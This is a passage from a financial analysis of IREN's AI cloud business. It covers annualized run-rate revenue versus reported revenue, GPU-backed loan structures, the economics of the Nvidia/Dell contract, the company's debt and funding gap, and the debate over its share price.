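Microsoft's three buildings account for only half of the ARR IREN still has to add, though they got most of the attention in November. If IREN delivered all three on time and added nothing else, its operating ARR would be about $2.5 billion. To reach its target, it also has to roughly quadruple the ARR from other customers in four or five months. That is possible if many GPUs are close to entering service, but the September quarter's figures give little evidence of the pace IREN needs.

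### Operating ARR and reported revenue

IREN reported $200 million of AI cloud revenue for the September quarter and $1 billion of operating ARR at the end of it. On the same annual basis, the quarter's revenue would come to $800 million, or 80% of operating ARR.

The remaining gap comes from Horizon 1. IREN delivered it in August, so it earned rent for only part of the quarter, but ARR at the end of September included its full annual rent. The table below assumes that all $65 million of leasing revenue came from Microsoft. 金融界 put the rest, revenue from AI cloud services, at $135 million.

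| | One quarter at the operating ARR | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1 | $121m | $65m |
| Other customers | $129m | $135m |
| **Total** | **$250m** | **$200m** |

Horizon 1 earned about $56 million less than it would have in a full quarter. That is slightly more than the $50 million gap, so the other customers paid a little more than their estimated ARR implies. Rounding or revenue from the newly acquired Mirantis could explain the difference.

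IREN expects to recognize about a quarter of the $1 billion, or about $250 million, as revenue in the December quarter. GPUs already in service should earn that much in three months, and any that enter service during the quarter would add to it.

The gap was wider in June. Operating ARR was $0.5 billion at the end of that month, but the quarter's AI cloud revenue was $70.5 million, or $282 million annualized. IREN had commissioned many of the GPUs too late in the quarter to generate much revenue from them.

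June's operating ARR of $0.5 billion works out to $125 million a quarter, close to the $135 million that IREN reported from AI cloud services in the following quarter. Operating ARR seems to be a good guide to the next quarter's revenue, though this is only one comparison.

### What the $4 billion means for revenue

Even if IREN meets its latest target date, it will not report $4 billion of AI cloud revenue in the fiscal year to June 2027. The estimate below excludes Nvidia and assumes that the GPUs already operating in September keep generating $1 billion a year and that the remaining $3 billion of ARR starts all at once on the target date.

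| Quarter ended | Target met on January 31 | Target met at the end of February |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 (reported) | $200m | $200m |
| December 2026 | $250m | $250m |
| March 2027 | $750m | $500m |
| June 2027 | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| **Fiscal year** | **$2,200m** | **$1,950m** |

On these assumptions, IREN's AI cloud revenue for the year would be about half of the ARR target. A one-month delay would cut that revenue by $250 million but leave the target at $4 billion.

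Revenue could be higher if some of the GPUs start earlier. It could also be lower, because IREN expects revenue to build up in the months after it delivers each data center, as customers test and accept the machines.

An earlier target took longer to turn into revenue. In September 2025, IREN aimed for more than $500 million of ARR by the end of March 2026 from about 23,000 GPUs, or about $2.48 per GPU-hour. In February it had contracts for about $0.4 billion at Prince George, the British Columbia campus where it was installing these GPUs, and by early May it had contracts for $0.5 billion there.

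Operating ARR across the company reached $0.5 billion at the end of June, three months after the target date. IREN first reported AI cloud services revenue at that pace in the September quarter. If the $4 billion target follows the same pattern, this capacity would first bring in about $1 billion of quarterly revenue in the September 2027 quarter rather than the June quarter.

### Where ARR can mislead

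Contracted ARR is useful for judging whether IREN has found customers for its planned capacity, and operating ARR is useful for estimating what its working GPUs will soon earn. Target ARR is much less reliable because IREN can miss it if construction runs late, hardware arrives late or too few customers sign up.

EconoTimes expanded "ARR" as "annual recurring revenue," a term software companies use for subscriptions they expect customers to renew. IREN uses it to mean annualized run-rate revenue, which doesn't imply renewal. When a five-year contract ends, IREN has to find a new customer for the old GPUs or replace them.

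Short contracts can make ARR look especially high. At IREN's recent short-term price of about $40 million per IT MW per year, a three-month contract would add $40 million per MW to operating ARR but bring in only $10 million in revenue. The effect on the total is probably small for now, since IREN said in July that its contracts averaged about four years.

ARR also leaves out costs, so the Nvidia contract adds $0.7 billion to it regardless of what the Dell machines cost. IREN had a net loss of $263 million in the September quarter, even as its operating ARR doubled.

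## Financing the purchase and what it could earn

By early December 2026, IREN had not announced a loan for the Dell machines, although it must pay for each batch within 30 days of shipment. It had closed two larger GPU financings earlier in the year, one at about 6% interest and the other at 9%. On similar terms, the Nvidia contract should cover the machines and the interest and leave roughly $0.9 billion over five years. From that, IREN would still have to pay overheads, tax and the cost of converting the halls.

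### How a GPU loan works

The borrower is usually a subsidiary that owns the GPUs and collects the rent. According to IREN's June 1 *Form 8-K* (2026), its subsidiary IE US Hardware 3 borrowed $3.6 billion to buy the machines for Microsoft. About $1.5 billion was a loan arranged by Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, and the other $2.1 billion came from selling notes to investors.

Hardware 3 pledged everything it owns to the lenders, including the GPUs and the payments due from Microsoft. The payments matter more to them than the GPUs because Microsoft will almost certainly pay its bills, while used GPUs can lose value quickly.

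The subsidiary draws the loan in stages as it needs the money, and pays a 0.40% annual fee on the undrawn amount. It then repays principal and interest over the life of the contract. The last payment is due by December 31, 2031, or earlier if Microsoft pays its final fee before then. Lenders therefore expect to be repaid in full without selling the used GPUs.

Hardware 3 must keep its debt service coverage ratio, which is its income after costs divided by its loan payments, at 1.05 or higher. The bank loan's early-repayment terms apply if the ratio stays below 1.10 for six months or if debt exceeds 65% of the project's cost.

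IREN has not guaranteed the whole debt, but it promised that another subsidiary would run the service properly. It also promised to cover a shortfall if Microsoft rejected or terminated part of the capacity and Hardware 3 could not make up the money by selling or re-renting those GPUs. This leaves the lenders with the small risk that Microsoft doesn't pay, and IREN with most of the risk of not delivering the service.

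A customer prepayment works like a second loan, usually without interest. Cape Fear Advisors found in IREN's filing that IREN returns Microsoft's prepayment as credits against fees due after the second year. IREN therefore gets cash when it needs to buy GPUs and collects less later.

The Energy Mag's *IREN Secures $3.6B Financing for Microsoft GPU AI Buildout at ~5.9% Cost* (2026) described the deal as part of a wave of lending against GPUs, data centers and contracts with large cloud companies. CoreWeave, Core Scientific and Hut 8 had also borrowed heavily for AI infrastructure that year.

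### Borrowing at 6% and at 9%

IREN's second large financing will pay for air-cooled Blackwell GPUs for Mackenzie, its campus in British Columbia. Funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, led the $2.4 billion deal, and the bond manager PIMCO took part as adviser to some of the investors. The table uses the June filing, IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026) of August 27, and 金融界's *Blue Owl(OWL.US)联手PIMCO，为IREN(IREN.US)量身定制24亿美元GPU融资* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the Mackenzie deal.

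| | Microsoft, Childress | Mackenzie |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $3.6bn | $2.4bn |
| Average interest rate | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Customers | Investment grade | Not investment grade |
| Debt as a share of GPU cost | About 63% | 90% |
| Debt and prepayments together | 96% | More than 100% |
| Due | By the end of 2031 | 2.5 years after funding |

The customers' credit explains only part of the difference in rates. The Mackenzie lenders are also financing much more of the hardware's cost, so a fall in GPU prices would hurt them sooner. Kurt Tenenbaum of Blue Owl said the deal combined equipment financing with direct lending to IREN, which suggests the lenders also looked at IREN's own ability to repay.

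At Mackenzie, debt and prepayments together exceed the cost of the GPUs, and IREN plans to spend the extra on data centers. This helps it build faster, but IREN has to use the same customers' fees to repay the lenders and offset the prepayments. If a customer fails, IREN could lose the income and still owe the debt.

The Mackenzie financing, like the Microsoft deal, pays out in tranches as IREN buys equipment, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Watkins Advises Blue Owl on Financing for IREN GPU Infrastructure Deployment* (2026). IREN therefore doesn't pay interest on the full amount before the machines arrive.

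The Mackenzie loan's term would be too short for the Dell order. If IREN borrowed $1.44 billion, or 90% of the price, at 9% and repaid it in 30 equal monthly payments, each would be about $54 million. The rent Nvidia pays would leave only about $49 million a month after direct costs, at the 86% margin used below. IREN would need a longer loan, or one with a large final payment that it would have to refinance.

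### The missing loan for the Dell order

IREN said in May that it was moving ahead with financing for the purchase. The loan, which would be backed by IREN's contracts with Nvidia and a leading AI lab, was still among the company's priorities in November.

Other figures from November also indicate that the loan had not closed. Chief financial officer Anthony Lewis said IREN had raised $6.5 billion of GPU financing since May, 金融界 reported. The Microsoft deal and the $2.8 billion of financings IREN announced in August, including Mackenzie, account for essentially all of that amount. IREN does not appear to have announced since then that the loan has closed, nor does it appear to have announced a prepayment from Nvidia.

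The contract could support a large loan. If IREN borrowed 90% of the purchase price at 9% and repaid it in five equal annual payments, it would owe about $370 million a year and have about $585 million to pay it with. The coverage ratio would be about 1.6, well above the minimum in the Microsoft deal.

Nvidia's credit should bring the rate closer to 6% than to 9%. But lenders may charge more if the loan also depends on the AI lab, whose credit is probably weaker. IREN is also negotiating in a worse market than in May. *IREN Says New AI Cloud Customers Are Prepaying 90% of the Chips* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that IREN aims to cover 90% of GPU costs with loans and prepayments combined, but lenders may refuse to lend the full 90%. If they applied the 65% limit from the Microsoft deal, IREN could borrow only $1.04 billion and would have to find the other $560 million itself, unless Nvidia paid some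 of it in advance.

### What the contract could earn

At $0.68 billion a year, revenue from renting out the systems would equal their $1.6 billion price after about 2.4 years. IREN calculates payback after subtracting direct costs, such as electricity and repairs. If those costs take 14% of revenue, payback is about 2.7 years.

The 14% comes from IREN's AI cloud business, which had a gross margin of 86% before depreciation in the September quarter. The margin was about the same in the March and June quarters, before Microsoft started paying rent for Horizon 1, so it does not depend on that contract. But 86% could be too high for the Nvidia contract, because most of IREN's earlier GPUs were in British Columbia, where cooling is easier, and Nvidia is buying a managed service that needs more staff and software.

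Electricity alone is unlikely to change the result much. Running 60 MW all year takes about 526,000 megawatt-hours. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, that would cost $26 million, or about 4% of the contract's annual revenue.

IREN's newer contracts pay back faster. In August, it reported a payback of about two years on recent three-year contracts. In November, Lewis gave an example of a five-year contract at $20 million per MW that recovered the cost of its GPUs in about 18 months. A customer prepayment covered half of the hardware cost in that example, which shortened the payback without increasing the total the customer would pay.

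Over the full five years, with 90% of the Dell price borrowed at 9%, the Nvidia contract looks like this:

| | Five-year total |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.40bn |
| Direct costs, at 14% of revenue | −$0.48bn |
| Dell systems | −$1.60bn |
| Interest | −$0.41bn |
| **Left before conversion, overheads and tax** | **$0.91bn** |

The interest assumes five equal annual payments. Monthly payments would reduce it to about $0.35 billion, because IREN would repay the principal sooner.

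Borrowing makes the return on IREN's own money look very high. IREN would put up $160 million for the hardware and keep about $215 million a year after loan payments, so it would recover its investment in about nine months.

#### Changing the margin, interest rate and start date

The next table shows how much would be left at other margins and interest rates, still with 90% of the price borrowed.

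| Gross margin | 6% interest | 9% interest | 12% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | $1.05bn | $0.91bn | $0.77bn |
| 80% | $0.85bn | $0.71bn | $0.56bn |
| 70% | $0.51bn | $0.37bn | $0.22bn |

Running costs matter more than the terms of the loan. Borrowing at 6% instead of 9% would save about $140 million over five years, but IREN would lose that saving if its margin fell by just over four percentage points. At 9% interest, IREN would need a margin of about 59% to break even on the hardware.

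If there were a six-month delay after the machines arrived, IREN would have about $0.85 billion left after paying the extra interest, provided Nvidia still rented them for a full five years. If the rental had a fixed end date instead, IREN would have about $0.62 billion left.

The surplus would disappear only if several problems occurred at once. The contract would roughly break even with a 70% margin, 12% interest and a six-month delay that did not extend its end date.

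#### The costs left out

IREN has not said what it will cost to convert the halls for the Nvidia systems. At an assumed $5 million per MW, the work would cost $300 million, a third of the $0.91 billion. IREN would then have $460 million of its own money in the project and need a little over two years to recover it.

Much of the profit in this deal comes from using the old mining halls instead of a new building. On the November call, Lewis gave an example of a liquid-cooled deployment costing $60 million per MW, of which a third, or $20 million, was for the data center. At that rate, a building for Nvidia's estimated 54 MW of IT load would cost about $1.1 billion, more than the whole surplus. The building would outlast the contract, which alone would not cover its cost.

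IREN also spent $224 million on overheads (administration and research) in the September quarter, more than its AI cloud revenue. That included $63 million of share-based pay. Nvidia's contract accounts for about 14% of the $4.7 billion revenue target. If it were assigned the same share of overheads, its costs would rise by about $130 million a year, or $650 million over five years. Together with a $300 million conversion, that would use up the surplus.

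Spreading overheads this way makes the order look worse than it is, because IREN would have most of these costs without Nvidia. Part of the money goes to developing sites that may not open for years. But the calculation shows that good contracts may not make IREN profitable if its overheads keep growing as fast as its revenue. Lewis expected cash operating expenses to rise by another $50 million to $60 million in the December quarter.

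### What the GPUs may be worth after five years

When the Nvidia contract ends in about 2032, IREN should own the machines free of debt. Selling them for 10% of what it paid would bring in $160 million.

Renting the GPUs out again could bring in more. If about 25,000 GPUs each earned $1 an hour for 90% of a sixth year, revenue would be roughly $200 million. That rate is about a third of what Nvidia is estimated to pay and far above the cost of electricity, which would be around 11 cents per GPU-hour at $50 per megawatt-hour.

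The best evidence for high resale or rental values is the doubled price of IREN's recent H100 contracts. Lewis stressed that the contracts were long, so customers expect to use the chips for years. But those customers signed during a severe shortage. If supply catches up by 2032, customers will compare Blackwell with much faster chips.

IREN could have to retire the machines while they still make money. With no spare grid power at Childress, each old GPU will take up electricity that a newer one could use. Once a new system earns enough extra per MW to pay for itself and for a liquid-cooled hall, IREN will make more money by replacing the Blackwells than by keeping them.

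For the Microsoft contract, IREN expected an annual return in the low double digits without debt and about 25% to 30% with it, according to *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The estimate rose as high as 50% if IREN borrowed more and counted the GPUs' remaining value. For the Nvidia contract, it is safer to treat any remaining value as a possible bonus, since the rent alone should repay the hardware.

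### IREN's cash, debt and funding gap

IREN could pay Dell without a loan, but the $1.6 billion purchase would use about 45% of the cash it held at the end of September. Ehsan reported that IREN had $3.52 billion then, down from $5.90 billion three months earlier.

Net debt, which is debt minus cash, rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion over the same three months. The later figure is total debt of $10.2 billion minus all of IREN's cash, including about $2.3 billion of restricted cash, most of which IREN has to spend on particular GPU deployments. Subtracting only unrestricted cash gives net debt of about $6.7 billion.

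IREN's debt consists largely of convertible notes, which pay low interest because holders can exchange them for shares if the price rises enough. One issue, according to an IREN filing on FinancialReports.eu, is $3 billion of notes that pay 1% a year and mature in 2033. IREN said that its maturities were concentrated in 2032 and later. Noteholders have no claim on particular GPUs and rank behind the lenders who do.

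IREN's planned spending is the more immediate problem. In August, it expected capital spending of up to $30 billion in the fiscal year to June 2027, 金融界 reported, and its shares fell by almost 13% the next day. By November, it had spent about $5 billion and planned to spend another $15 billion, for a total of about $20 billion for the year.

| Remaining plan to June 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Covered by cash and committed funding | $9bn |
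| Dependent on market conditions | $6bn |
| **Total** | **$15bn** |

If IREN spent the $15 billion evenly, the first $9 billion would last until about mid-March 2027. Dell's bills could arrive before then, so IREN probably has enough to pay them. But paying Dell from cash would leave less for other projects.

The loan for the Dell machines is probably part of the $6 billion funding gap, since no lender appears to have committed to it. A loan for 90% of the price would cover almost a quarter of the gap. On December 4, EconoTimes reported that the $6 billion still depended on the markets. IREN said it had funding for its revenue target of more than $4 billion, but that target excludes Nvidia, so the statement does not show whether the loan is secured.

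Lewis listed possible sources of funding worth $12 billion to $15 billion, at least twice the gap, without selling shares or more convertible notes. He expected IREN to have $10 billion of data centers and $6 billion of GPUs with no debt against them by June 2027, and it could borrow against these assets and its contracts. But some of those assets don't exist yet, and IREN needs part of the money to build them.

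Selling shares instead would heavily dilute existing shareholders. Ehsan put IREN's market value at about $7.5 billion on November 5. Raising $6 billion at that valuation would mean issuing about 330 million shares, increasing the share count by about 80%.

### The share price and the arguments about it

IREN's shares rose about 13% the day after it announced the Dell order. Investors had known about the Nvidia contract for almost three weeks, so they were probably reacting to the news that IREN had secured the hardware and to its new $4.4 billion revenue target. By November 5, the shares had fallen to $18.03, 76% lower than a year earlier.

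Much of the decline in IREN's shares that autumn was industry-wide. Between September 30 and November 6, IREN and CoreWeave each fell 47% and Nebius fell 45%, according to Cape Fear Advisors, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 8.5%. IREN's shares dropped 17% on November 5, before the company announced the Microsoft delay that evening. 金融界 linked that drop to a decline across AI infrastructure shares and a report that Microsoft was reviewing its suppliers more strictly.

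Investors who favor the company point to rising prices, large prepayments and a backlog of $20.3 billion, almost three times its market value. That last comparison is weaker than it sounds because backlog is revenue, not profit. The Nvidia contract, for example, adds $3.4 billion to the backlog but leaves only about $0.9 billion after direct costs, hardware and interest.

The bearish case rests on IREN's debt, possible delays and its reliance on a few large customers. IREN's adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $66 million in the September quarter, or $264 million a year at that pace, against $10.2 billion of debt. These earnings should rise quickly as more GPUs enter service, but each delay leaves the company with less income to support its debt.

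Bears can read the 90% prepayment in the latest contract as a sign of the customer's weaker credit as well as strong demand, since co-chief executive Daniel Roberts said that customers with weaker credit tend to prepay more. The prepayment still protects IREN. If the customer fails after paying for most of the GPUs, IREN keeps the machines and loses much less.

Roberts rejected a comparison with WeWork, which took long leases on offices and rented the space out for short periods. He said IREN owns its land, power connections and data centers, has not borrowed against them, and has not signed $100 billion of contracts with AI labs. Owning the sites is an advantage because IREN can delay construction without owing rent on empty buildings. However, one of its near-term priorities is to borrow against the four Microsoft buildings, which would reduce that protection.

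He also called market conditions a dislocation that was unlikely to last, and said IREN could be patient. That argument is more convincing for sites IREN has barely started than for the Dell order. IREN can postpone a new campus until borrowing is cheaper, but it must pay Dell within 30 days of each shipment.
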